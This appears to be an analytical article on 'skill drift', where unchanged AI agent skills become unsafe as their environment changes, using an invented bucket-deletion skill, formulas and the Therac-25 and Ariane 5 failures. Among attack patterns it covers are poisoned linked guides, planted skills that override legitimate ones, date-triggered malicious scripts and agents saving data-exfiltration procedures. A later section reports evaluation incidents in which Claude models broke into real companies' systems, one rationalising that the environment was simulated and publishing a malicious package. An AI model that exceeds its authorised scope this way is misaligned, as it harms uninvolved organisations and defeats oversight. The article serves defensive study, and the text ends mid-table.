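# Skill drift in deployed agents: how unchanged skills become unsafe when their environment changes

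## Agent skills and the environments they act on

An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads to carry out one kind of task. The agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it read files, execute commands and call other software. People write skills for jobs such as filling in PDF forms, reviewing code or tidying up after a software release, and the same skill is used in many sessions, often for many users. Many skills depend on things outside their own folder, such as web pages, software libraries, stored data and accounts on remote services. Skill drift happens when changes in these things cause a skill to start doing harm, even though nobody has edited it.

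Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the usual format for skills in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, report that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, and that community marketplaces now hold hundreds of thousands of packages. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, a blog post from the day after the standard came out, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified".

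### A folder that the agent reads on demand

A skill in this format is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. That file has a short header with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose or numbered steps. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference files. Anthropic's launch post, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), likens writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. In both cases, the writer counts on the reader to fill in whatever the text leaves out.

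The agent reads a skill's folder in stages, which the standard's introductory page, *What are Agent Skills?*, calls discovery, activation and execution. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Agent Skills*. When a request seems to match a description, the agent opens SKILL.md and reads the full instructions. It then opens other files or runs scripts as the task requires. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a PDF, an agent with a PDF skill reads the main instructions but doesn't open the separate file on form-filling, because there is no form to fill in. If the agent runs a script, the model receives only the script's output, not its code.

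The host is the model together with the agent program that loads a skill, interprets it and acts on it. The model decides whether a skill is relevant by comparing the request with the skill's description, not by a fixed rule. Different hosts can also treat the same skill file differently. For example, an optional field in the file's header lists the tools the skill may use. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies this list when it authorises tool use, but that Anthropic's software kit for building agents does not read the field. Under that kit, the skill runs with whatever tools the surrounding application grants.

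### The four parts of a skill

A folder layout is a packaging convention, and it leaves open what kind of thing is in the package. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the research on agent skills, define a skill as a tuple of four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). Write O for what the agent can observe, G for its possible goals, H for the history of its observations and actions so far, A for the actions open to it, and Σ for the library of other skills it can call. Then:

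- C : O × G → {0, 1} is the applicability condition. Given what the agent observes and what it is trying to do, C determines whether the skill applies.
- π : O × H → A ∪ Σ is the policy, the part that does the work. It maps the current observation and the history to a next action or to a call on another skill. Prose instructions, program code, a trained controller or a mixture can all serve as π.
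- T : O × H × G → {0, 1} is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, successfully or otherwise.
- R = (name, params, returns) is the interface through which the agent, another skill or an outside program calls the skill.

Jiang and colleagues argue that each of the four parts is needed by describing what fails without it. Without C, a skill cannot select itself when it applies. Without T, its caller cannot tell when to resume. Without R, nothing can call the skill programmatically, and without π, the skill is only a label. The scheme follows the "options" of reinforcement learning, which consist of a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping condition, and adds R.

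A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search. A skill may call a tool as one of several steps. A plan is how an agent breaks down one task for one session, whereas a skill persists across sessions and includes its own procedure for execution.

A SKILL.md file matches the tuple only loosely. The description serves as C, the instructions and scripts make up π, and the name is most of what the file offers as R. T has no field of its own. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) coded the contents of 180 skills by hand and found a prescribed sequence of steps in 68% of them, but only a smaller subset gave exit criteria or steps to take afterwards. In the rest, the model presumably decides when the job is done.

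The definition also implies that an unchanged skill can behave differently when its environment changes, because C, π and T all take O as an input. The same files can apply on different occasions, lead to different actions and stop at different points, depending on the state of the world. This is by design, since a skill that did the same thing whatever the agent observed would be of little use.

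### From author to standing approval

Writing a skill takes no programming. In the software-engineering skills that Gao and colleagues collected, the median SKILL.md was a page or two of text, at 1,678 tokens in a public registry and 1,114 in developers' own repositories. Only 14% of the registry skills and 8% of the repository skills came with a scripts folder. Publishing is about as easy. The registry, skills.sh, belongs to the web-hosting company Vercel, and Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* offers installation with a single command. Open marketplaces mostly don't review skills before publication. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 42,447 skills from two of these marketplaces in December 2025, and neither required a security review.

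Developers often leave a skill unedited after adopting it. Gao and colleagues traced 2,462 software-engineering skills that developers had copied from the registry into their own projects. Three quarters of the copies were nearly verbatim, and 53% were not edited after adoption. The 53% figure does not measure how many of those skills' environments had changed in the meantime.

Organisations can be stricter. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, recommends that somebody other than the author read every file in the folder, run the scripts in an isolated test environment, list the commands the skill calls for, and check that any web addresses lead to the expected domains. It also recommends keeping a record of the packages and outside services each skill depends on. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes a procedure for organisations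 that require review. An owner sees one fixed version of each submission, with every file and, for an update, the differences from the version already in use. The author can keep editing a private copy, but colleagues stay on the approved version until an owner approves the next. Under the "Open" setting, the usual default on the smaller Team plans, members can publish to everyone without review.

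Li and colleagues describe a standard trust model in which a single approval at installation covers every later session and any actions the skill may lead to. They add that the approval attaches to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its content, so anyone who later edits the skill inherits the approval. Some hosts limit what an approved skill can reach (Claude Code offers file and network isolation), but the standard does not require them to.

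Anthropic's procedure for organisations requires a new approval decision for each new version of a skill. Only a change to the files triggers that decision, and Anthropic's automated scans likewise run only when a member uploads or edits a skill. An approved skill whose files stay the same therefore gets neither a new decision nor a new scan. However, in its enterprise guide, Anthropic advises organisations to rerun their evaluations of a skill periodically, as workflows and models evolve, though it doesn't propose an interval.

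### What lies outside the folder

A skill's environment is everything its behaviour depends on other than its own files and the host. A new version of a software library that the skill installs changes the environment, while a new version of the model changes the host. The most useful way to classify the parts of an environment is by who can change them, because the person who approved the skill often cannot.

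| Part of the environment | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Which account or project the agent works in, whether it has network access | The user, or the organisation's administrators |
| Credentials and permissions | An access key that allows deletion | The organisation's administrators |
| Data | Files, database tables, storage | The user, colleagues with access, and the programs they run |
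| Services | A cloud provider's interface for managing storage | A third party: the provider |
| Packages | A helper library on a public registry | A third party: the library's maintainers |
| Pages | Online documentation | A third party, or anyone at all if the page is an open wiki |

Several parties can also control the same part of the environment. A package's maintainers decide what goes into its next release, while an organisation may decide which registry its machines download it from. Changes can be malicious, since an attacker can gain control of a page or package.

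Skills vary in how much they depend on their environment. Of the 180 skills that Gao and colleagues classified, a quarter gave instructions for preparing the environment, typically by installing packages or setting up access keys, and 72% pointed to reference material, either outside documentation or files in the same folder. The researchers sampled evenly across subject areas, so these figures indicate how widely the practices recur but don't estimate how common they are among all skills. Anthropic warns in its documentation that even a trustworthy skill can become compromised when its external dependencies change.

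Two people can also run the same skill in different environments on the same day. Through Anthropic's API, skills run in a container with no network access and no way to install packages. In Claude Code, they have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. On claude.ai, network access depends on user or administrator settings. Reviewing a skill in one of these environments therefore covers only part of what it could do in another.

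### An invented example: release cleanup

The following skill is invented, and so is the company that uses it. Software teams often create temporary storage while they prepare a release and want to be rid of it afterwards. In cloud services such storage comes in "buckets", named containers for files. An engineer writes this SKILL.md, in which GUIDE_URL stands for the web address of a guide that an outside company publishes:

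```
---
name: release-cleanup
description: Remove temporary storage after a software release.
  Use when the user asks to clean up after a release.
---
1. Read the cleanup guide at GUIDE_URL and follow its steps.
2. Install the package tmp-bucket-helper.
3. Delete every storage bucket whose name begins with "tmp-".
4. Stop when no such bucket is left.
```

In Jiang and colleagues' terms, C holds when a release is over and the user wants to clean up. The policy π is the first three steps plus whatever the guide adds to them. T is the fourth step. R is just the name, since the file lists no parameters or return value.

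The effect of these lines depends almost entirely on things outside them. The outside company can rewrite the guide at any time. The second step names no version, so the agent will normally get the latest release published by the package's maintainers. Administrators at the engineer's company decide what the agent's access key permits, and any colleague who can create a bucket can give it a name that begins with "tmp-".

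On the day the engineer writes the skill, all such buckets hold scratch files (build leftovers and test output) that nobody will miss. A careful colleague reads the folder, follows the link, inspects the current release of the package, looks through the buckets and rightly approves the skill. The third step is harmless because people at the company happen to keep only scratch files under that prefix. No file in the folder records this habit, and no step checks that it still holds. The stopping condition offers no protection either, because it also depends only on names and counts any bucket that begins with "tmp-" as unfinished work, whatever it contains.

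## What counts as skill drift

Jiang and colleagues list six threats to agents that use skills. One of them, "skill drift exploitation", is possible because a skill that was safe when written may become unsafe as its environment changes. An attacker who controls part of the environment, such as a web page the skill visits, can then change the skill's behaviour without changing the skill. Later in their survey, they describe the same process without an attacker, in which interfaces, data formats and surrounding workflows change over time and assumptions in the skill stop being true.

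That is enough to recognise a clear case, but it leaves open how much risk makes a skill unsafe and whether a skill that merely stops working has drifted. Researchers also use "drift" for several other kinds of skill failure.

### A working formula

The formula below is a working definition and doesn't come from the literature. Take a skill S and a host H, and keep both fixed. Let E(t) be the environment at time t, where t = 0 is the moment of approval. Let U be the event that a run of the skill includes an unsafe action or has an unsafe effect. The risk of a run at time t is

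r(t) = P(U | S, H, E(t)).

Let τ be the highest risk that the organisation using the skill tolerates. The skill is unsafe by drift at time t if

r(0) ≤ τ < r(t).

In words, the risk was acceptable at approval and no longer is, although the skill's files and the host are the same as before.

Suppose the company with the release-cleanup skill tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance that a run deletes something anyone needs. On the day of approval, every "tmp-" bucket holds scratch files, so r(0) is close to zero. Some months later, another team starts storing customer exports in buckets with the same prefix, because it keeps each export for only a few weeks. Now nearly every run deletes customer data. The risk may stay somewhat below 1, since the model doesn't act identically every time and might ask for confirmation before deleting a bucket named "tmp-customer-exports", but it is still hundreds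 of times the tolerated level.

U covers effects as well as actions because effects can change even when actions do not. In this example, the agent issues the same kind of command as before, and only the contents of the buckets differ. If the outside company had rewritten its cleanup guide instead, the agent might have taken new actions.

In the broad sense, skill drift is any such shift in what a skill does or causes, even if it doesn't cross the threshold. If the risk rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the skill has drifted but is still safe. Drift can also reverse without anyone repairing the skill. If the other team renames its buckets, the risk falls and the skill is safe again. A company that checked the skill before the exports arrived and again after the renaming would find nothing wrong either time.

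The formula refers to the environment as a whole because changes that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Suppose the agent's access key reaches only the engineers' own project. Another team can then use the "tmp-" prefix in a different project without harm. Extending the key to every project is also harmless, as long as only scratch files carry the prefix. The exports are at risk only once both changes have happened. *OpenART* (2026), a paper on testing agents by altering their surroundings, calls a closely related pattern "coalition-only activation". It also describes drift in nearly the same sense as the formula: a plan stays fixed while something it refers to changes, so that a valid step becomes an unsafe operation. In its experiments, agents first took in the altered material at a median of 23% of the way through a run, but the first unsafe action came at 64%. This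 is a reason to define r(t) over whole runs, since a check that stopped halfway would often have missed the unsafe action.

Comparing r(0) with r(t) also assumes that users make the same mix of requests and that the organisation keeps the same standard of harm. If a company lowers τ after a scare, a skill may become unsafe without having drifted. Because r(t) is only a probability, losing a log file counts the same as losing a customer database. Where possible losses differ that much, expected harm would be a better measure than r(t), and the rest of the definition could stay the same.

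### Working and being safe

A skill works if it carries out its procedure and reaches the result that its instructions describe. It is safe if the risk of harm is within the tolerated level. Changes in the environment can affect either property without the other, so there are four combinations, all of which the release-cleanup skill could produce:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | The skill deletes buckets of scratch files, as it did on the day of approval. | The skill deletes every "tmp-" bucket, including those that hold another team's customer exports. |
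| **Doesn't work** | The cloud provider retires the command for deleting buckets. The agent gets an error and stops, and scratch files pile up. | A new release of tmp-bucket-helper ignores the old option for filtering by name. The agent gets a list of all buckets and deletes live storage until the run crashes, before it reaches the scratch files. |

The skill that deletes customer exports is the hardest of these to notice because it finishes without an error and meets every success criterion written into it.

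A skill is stale when its assumptions about its environment no longer hold, as in three of the four cells. The skills in the bottom row rely on a command or an option that is gone, and the skill in the exports case relies on a habit that people at the company have dropped. Staleness is therefore a reason to review a skill, but it doesn't show whether the skill has become dangerous.

Most research on skill drift so far concerns whether skills work. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) define skill drift as the violation of an "environment contract", a testable assumption that must hold for the skill to execute as intended. They treat the security auditing of skills as a separate line of research. Their eight types of drift include moved web addresses, new versions, retired functions and changed login methods. These types come from software maintenance, where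 such changes usually stop a procedure from running.

However, Fan and colleagues argue that drift depends on the role a changed value plays in the skill, and this point also applies to safety. A version number in a comment can go out of date with no consequence, but the skill relies on the same number when it appears in an installation command. Most changes in the world leave the risk r(t) unchanged, so a list of everything that has changed since approval would be a poor guide to which skills are now unsafe.

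Whether a broken skill does harm depends a good deal on how it breaks. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) calls it "environment drift" when a remote service changes its addresses or parameter types but the skill's stored code for calling it stays the same. According to the survey, such code can fail silently unless something checks it against the service when it runs. An error message stops the agent or at least alerts it, but after a silent failure the agent continues with wrong data, as with the unfiltered list of buckets.

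*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) gives an idea of how much function skills can lose. It tests web agents on altered versions of the sites where they learned their skills. Across methods, the agents completed 40.97% of tasks in the base condition, 35.23% after perceptual changes and 18.69% after changes to execution conditions. The skill failure rate rose from 9.83% in the base condition to 27.60% after the execution changes. None of these figures estimates r(t), because a failed run may do no damage, and the run that deletes the customer exports would count as a success. Breakage could lower the risk if the agent stops at the first error, or raise it if the agent improvises a workaround.

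### Other failures that go by similar names

Some papers use "skill drift" for cases in which the skills themselves change, unlike in the definition above. Jiang and colleagues also use it in their tables for a risk of libraries in which agents write and revise their own skills. *SKILL-KD* (2026) uses it for the result of many small edits. In one case, a spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, with some rules tied to particular cells of particular spreadsheets. In the "skill-drift probe" in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026), the experimenters alter or remove the skills while keeping the task and the agent's policy fixed.

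Skill drift differs in the same way from "Update Drift", the seventh entry in the *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks. In Update Drift, installed skills fall out of step with known-good versions, either because nobody applies a patch or because the host automatically installs a malicious update. An automatic update changes the skill's files, so the result is a different skill that the old approval doesn't cover. Checking the files against a stored fingerprint catches this change, but it can't catch skill drift, because the fingerprint still matches.

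Missed patches are harder to separate from skill drift. Much of OWASP's evidence for them concerns flaws in the host, meaning the agent program, and includes 12,812 exploitable installations of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. But a script inside a skill can also have a flaw that nobody knows about when the skill is approved. If attackers later learn to exploit it by planting a specially built file where the script will read it, the risk rises because the data around the skill has changed, even though the skill's own files have not. This is both a missed patch and skill drift, and fixing the script and keeping hostile files away from it would both help.

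A collection of skills can get worse even if every skill in it is sound. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) study agents that write their own skills and add them to a library. They define library drift as the point at which an agent performs worse with its library than it would with no skills at all, and they attribute it to useful skills getting lost among stale and near-duplicate ones. Their experiment supports only part of this account. On 100 hard programming tasks, performance fell in only one condition, in which the library discarded skills too hastily and shrank to two; success ended 1.9 percentage points lower than it began. Doubling the library's maximum size from 50 to 100 skills made little difference to average performance, and they did not test an unlimited library.

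*More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026), a study from the data company Databricks, tested the effect of adding skills to an agent's library. It used 38 task-model pairs in which a particular skill was known to help, and compared a library of only the helpful skills with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. With 202 skills, the share of runs that passed fell by 21 percentage points. Song and Wei attribute 14 of these points to "skill shadowing", in which other skills' descriptions draw the agent away from the right skill. The remaining 7, which they attribute to the longer list of descriptions in the model's input, were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one task, counting coins in a video game, the agent chose a skill for extracting video frames in all 26 runs because its description looked like a better match. More often, the agent used no skill at all, which happened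 in 12.0% of runs with the small library and 38.5% with the largest.

Both studies measure task success in an environment that stays the same, and failures come from which skill the agent picks or what the library contains. In skill drift, the agent can pick the right skill and still do harm because the environment has changed.

Agents that learn from experience can also store a harmful procedure, which Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call skill misevolution in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. For example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and the agent saves the procedure as a skill. In a later session, somebody asks only for the standard scripts for a new project, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends out that project's secrets too. To isolate the effect, Mao and colleagues alternated malicious and benign tasks, then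 wiped everything except the skill library and gave the agent three more benign tasks, which a clean agent had handled without harm. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 of them caused harm in the final benign tasks, though all the agents ran on the same underlying model.

A skill of this kind is unsafe from the moment the agent writes it. It never met the condition r(0) ≤ τ, so it has not drifted, and a reviewer could have found the fault in its text on the first day. A reviewer of release-cleanup could not have found any customer exports on its first day, because none existed then.

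The closest concept outside the field of agents is statistical concept drift, in which the relation between a machine learning model's inputs and what it predicts changes after training. For example, a spam filter becomes outdated when spammers change their wording, even though the filter itself has not changed. The release-cleanup skill has a similar problem because it treats a "tmp-" prefix as a sign that a bucket is disposable, and that sign has become unreliable. But concept drift concerns a loss of accuracy, which engineers usually detect by comparing many predictions with the true answers. A skill makes no such series of predictions, and one new bucket or rewritten page can make it unsafe in a day. Loss of accuracy also does not measure how unsafe a skill has become, since a slight loss may be intolerable in a skill that deletes things and a large one may be harmless in a skill that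 suggests headlines.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose the company switches from a model that listed the buckets and asked before deleting anything to one that follows the instructions straight away. The risk rises although nothing outside the agent has changed. Under the definition this is not skill drift, because the host is different, but that is partly a choice of words. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around language models, describes the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance. One could count the model as part of a skill's environment. For a skill written in prose, one could even argue that the model is part of the skill, since its reading of the text determines the policy π.

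Keeping the two apart is useful in practice because an organisation that chooses its own models knows when it replaces one and can recheck all its skills that day, but it gets no comparable signal when another team's bucket appears. A move to another agent program is also a known change that can prompt a recheck. OWASP describes a skill whose header marks it as destructive. When somebody ports the skill to a platform that doesn't support the marking, the warning silently disappears.

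If the host and the environment both change, a test could in principle separate their effects by running the old host in the new environment and the new host in the old one. If the old host is also unsafe in the new environment, drift is enough to explain the harm. If only the new host in the new environment is unsafe, both changes were necessary and neither can be singled out as the cause. In practice the test may be impossible, because the old model or the old state of a web page may no longer be available.

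A new skill installed beside an old one lies outside the old skill's folder and isn't part of the host, so it belongs to the old skill's environment. Whether the old skill drifts depends on how the new one affects it. If the agent picks the new skill instead, as in Song and Wei's experiment, the old skill doesn't run, and any harm comes from the new one. But skills can call other skills. OWASP notes that OpenClaw gives skills in a user's workspace precedence over built-in ones, so a planted skill can take the place of a legitimate one. An unchanged skill that calls the legitimate one by name would then drift, because it would run the planted one and become riskier.

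These answers follow from counting risk per run of the skill. A company may care more about risk per user request, whichever skill the agent chooses. That count would also include harm from choosing the wrong skill. Both counts are valid, but anyone making a claim about risk needs to state which one they are using.

A skill's author can also plan the change from the start. Suppose the author controls the guide that the skill links to, keeps it harmless until the company has approved the skill, and then adds an instruction to copy out access keys. The skill is unsafe by drift because its risk was low at approval and is high now, and the formula doesn't include intentions. The author has committed drift exploitation, just as an outsider who broke into the same page would have. The author's dishonesty may still matter to a court or a marketplace.

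The formula works less well when the trigger is in the folder. OWASP uses the heading "Context-Dependent Malice" for skills that behave well in tests and turn harmful only under certain conditions, such as a particular user, file or date. A script with the line "after 1 March, upload the keys" is low-risk in February and high-risk in April, though its files haven't changed. It is more useful to call this a malicious skill than drift, even though it fits the formula literally, because a reviewer could have read the harmful instruction, whereas a reviewer of the skill with the linked guide could have found at most the link.

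Finally, the reviewer may have been wrong about the environment from the start. If one "tmp-" bucket already held customer exports on the day of approval and the reviewer overlooked them, then r(0) was above τ and the approval was a mistake. The same holds if the reviewer tried the skill in a more restricted environment than its users have. These are two separate environments rather than one that changed over time, and E(0) has to be the one in which people will use the skill.

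Whether an incident resulted from a review error or a later change is a factual question, but it may be impossible to answer. Investigators have to find out when the first export went into a "tmp-" bucket, and they cannot tell the two causes apart without a record of what the reviewer saw or what the storage held at the time. A stricter critic would call the approval mistaken in either case, arguing that a skill that deletes by name alone was defective from the start and the exports only exposed the defect.

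## Whether a skill can be safe apart from its environment

If that critic is right, better reviewers would solve most of the problem, because they would reject skills like this one on the first day. The opposing view is that no review, however good, can support a permanent approval. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether a run does harm depends on its effects.
2. Those effects depend on the skill, the host and the environment together.
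3. A reviewer examines the skill in one environment, or only reads its files and examines it in none.
4. The environment can change without the reviewer's consent.

If all four are true, a verdict of "safe" is valid only while its assumptions hold, and a reviewer who approves a skill with no end date claims more than they could know.

Few people would deny that harm depends on effects, and the customer exports show how colleagues can change the environment without asking the reviewer. The claim that effects depend on all three things together needs more support. Two well-documented accidents show how badly things can go wrong when people assume that software stays safe wherever it is used.

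### Two accidents with reused software

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces two of the overdoses, both at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, to a timing fault. The operator entered a treatment, moved the cursor to the command line, then went back to correct the type or energy of the beam, all within about eight seconds. The software needed roughly that long to set the machine's magnets and missed the correction. The screen showed the new treatment, but part of the machine was still set for the old one.

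The older Therac-20 had the same software fault but injured nobody. It had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software instead. In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL left out remaining software errors on the grounds that extensive testing, partly on machines in the field, had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

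The Therac-20's record of harmless use was evidence about its software and interlocks together, so it could not show that the software would be safe without the interlocks. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used". They also warn against blaming an accident on a single cause, and the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared code but did not run identical programs, so the comparison concerns only one fault in two settings.

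The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One software function aligned the instruments before lift-off and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because on Ariane 4 this allowed the countdown to restart quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

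This function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the number could not reach that limit while the function was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, the conversion failed in the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, in the active unit, which ran the same software. Both units shut down. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

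Ariane's engineers had considered this kind of failure. They identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, protected four, and judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anybody had used trajectory data to test that judgement. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Testers exposed the unit to conditions harsher than they expected on Ariane 5, but never to its flight path. In simulations of the whole flight, software models took the unit's place, partly because the unit already counted as qualified. The tests therefore missed the fault. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, says that they were not representative enough.

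In both accidents, engineers knowingly put software into a new machine, whereas in skill drift the skill stays in place and its surroundings change. The accidents are good evidence that effects depend on surroundings, but they don't show how often surroundings change unannounced. They also show that people can overlook the consequences of a change even when they planned it themselves, and a reviewer gets much less warning from another team's new bucket than from a new rocket.

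### A false description of the environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

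Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. Four of the six affected the same company. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website's domain, and when the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and broke in. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. The same kind of attack would have counted as solving the exercise if the test environment had been sealed.

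The environment in these incidents was misdescribed rather than changed, and no skill file was involved, so they are not examples of skill drift. They support the narrower point that the same instructions can be harmless or harmful depending on whether a statement about the environment is true. Anthropic says checking all routes to the internet before the tests began could have helped prevent the incidents.

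### What a review can establish

Engineers who verify large systems part by part often state their results in assume-guarantee form: if assumption A holds, the component guarantees G. For a skill S on a host H, G can be the condition that the risk of an unsafe run stays within the tolerated level τ. In the notation of the working definition, the claim is that

P(U | S, H, E) ≤ τ for every environment E in which A holds.

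For release-cleanup, A would include at least the assumptions that every "tmp-" bucket the agent's key can reach holds only files nobody needs, that the guide contains only sensible cleanup steps, and that the current release of tmp-bucket-helper works as documented. A has to be checkable separately from G, because if A were simply "the skill will delete nothing that anyone needs", the claim would be true of almost any deletion skill and therefore useless.

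Review can establish the conditional claim, but not that A will continue to hold. The colleague who looked through the buckets found that part of A was true of the company's storage that day, but the approval does not keep it true. When the exports arrive, the conditional claim remains correct but no longer applies. G may still hold by luck, since A is sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so a stale skill can still be safe.

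A simple bound shows how much depends on A. Let p be the probability that A still holds, as judged by somebody who hasn't checked. If A holds, the risk of a run is at most τ, and if A has failed, the risk could be as high as 1. Therefore

risk ≤ pτ + (1 − p).

Suppose the company tolerates a risk of one in a thousand and is 99% sure that A still holds. The bound is then about 1.1%, eleven times the tolerated level. If A has a 1% chance of failing each month and nobody restores it, p falls to about 0.89 after a year and the bound rises above 11%. These numbers are invented and the bound is a worst case. But almost all of the bound here comes from the 1 − p term, and studying the files more closely does not reduce that term unless it leads somebody to rewrite the skill so that it assumes less.

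Even under this argument, some approvals could reasonably last for years. For example, a skill that suggests headlines and uses no tools relies on very few assumptions about its environment.

Several of the Ariane board's recommendations amount to writing down the assumptions on which a component's safety depends. The board asked for explicit restrictions on the use of equipment, for reviewers to identify the code's implicit assumptions and check them against those restrictions, and for specifications to include trajectory data. It argued that every mission-critical device should have a mandatory declaration of its limits, and that such a declaration for the inertial reference system would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

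Li and colleagues point out that the skill format doesn't require a skill to state what resources it needs, so neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a particular sandbox is adequate. They also note that inspecting a skill's contents doesn't reveal everything the skill will lead an agent to do across all possible requests. For skills written in prose, reviewers therefore usually have evidence for the conditional claim, not proof.

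### The objection that the skill was never safe

The critic can accept all of this and reply that A was unreasonable, because anyone could have seen that a naming habit might lapse or an outside company might rewrite its guide. On this view, trusting either was a latent defect.

The Ariane report lends this view some support. The same type of unit had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure, yet the board attributed the loss of Ariane 5 to "specification and design errors". It also recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct, rather than correct until shown to be at fault. The Therac-20's software likewise had its fault all along, whether or not it could hurt anyone.

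The objection applies to much of the "tmp-" example. A strict reviewer could have asked the engineer to copy the guide into the skill's folder. The reviewer could also have required the company's build program to label each scratch bucket as disposable when creating it, and the skill to delete by label instead of by name. These changes take little work and would have saved the exports in the original story.

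But the improved skill relies on the label. Suppose another team later creates its own export buckets by copying the build program's settings, including the label. The skill then deletes customer data again, although few reviewers would have called it careless to trust a label that a program sets automatically. The critic could demand a further check, such as a list of approved buckets, but then somebody has to keep the list correct. The agent has to learn which buckets are disposable, and that information can't all be in the folder because the buckets don't exist yet when the engineer writes the skill.

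If relying on any changeable fact is a defect, every useful deletion skill is defective, and the word no longer helps a reviewer decide which ones to reject. Under a more workable standard, an assumption would be a defect if a competent reviewer could have foreseen its failure and a safer alternative was reasonably practical. By that standard, trusting the prefix was probably a defect, but trusting the label probably wasn't. Good review can therefore make drift rarer by replacing fragile assumptions with more reliable ones, but some assumptions always remain.

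### The objection that the agent would notice

Someone could also accept that environments change but object that an agent with a well-written skill or a capable model would notice the change in time. The engineer could add a step to release-cleanup: "Before deleting a bucket, check its contents. If it holds anything other than build leftovers or test output, stop and ask." An agent that followed this step would probably not delete a bucket full of files called "customer-export".

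It might not spare the same exports if the files had names like "part-0001.gz", which could also be build output. A harder case is a scratch bucket whose contents haven't changed, but which a colleague's monthly report has begun to read from. Looking inside the bucket would reveal nothing unusual. The agent would have to check the access logs, and the engineer would have to think of that in advance.

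Adding a check for every conceivable change may also make a skill less effective. Jiang and colleagues discuss results from SkillsBench, a benchmark with 86 tasks, where moderately detailed skills raised agents' pass rates by 18.8 percentage points and exhaustive ones lowered them by 2.9 points. They caution that this is a single benchmark without peer review. The result suggests that adding more text to a skill can eventually hurt performance, but it is only indirect evidence against defensive writing, because those skills were exhaustive in their documentation rather than their safety checks.

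A capable model might notice changes that the author didn't foresee. The three models in Anthropic's incidents all came across signs that their targets were real, and they reacted differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company's system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop the attack in any of the four.
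- Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. Its written reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the environment was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities behind the security certificates and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
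- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it worked out that the target had no connection with the exercise, and it stopped.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison. It also says that even the model that stopped went further than it should have. This is Anthropic's own account, and when it was published the company was still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

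The setting was also unusually difficult. The prompt contained a false statement about internet access, the task was to attack something, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. An agent cleaning up storage has less reason to explain away a surprising file, so the incidents don't indicate how often agents would miss a change in ordinary work. They do show that a model can notice the truth and carry on, or notice it only after doing damage, as a storage agent would if it recognised customer data just after deleting it.

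The table applies both objections to changes that could affect release-cleanup. The third row concerns the improved version that deletes by label.

| Change | Could a strict reviewer have prevented the harm? | Could the agent notice before deleting? |
|---|---|---|
| Another team stores plainly named customer exports under "tmp-" | Yes, by rejecting deletion by name alone | Probably, if it looks inside the bucket |
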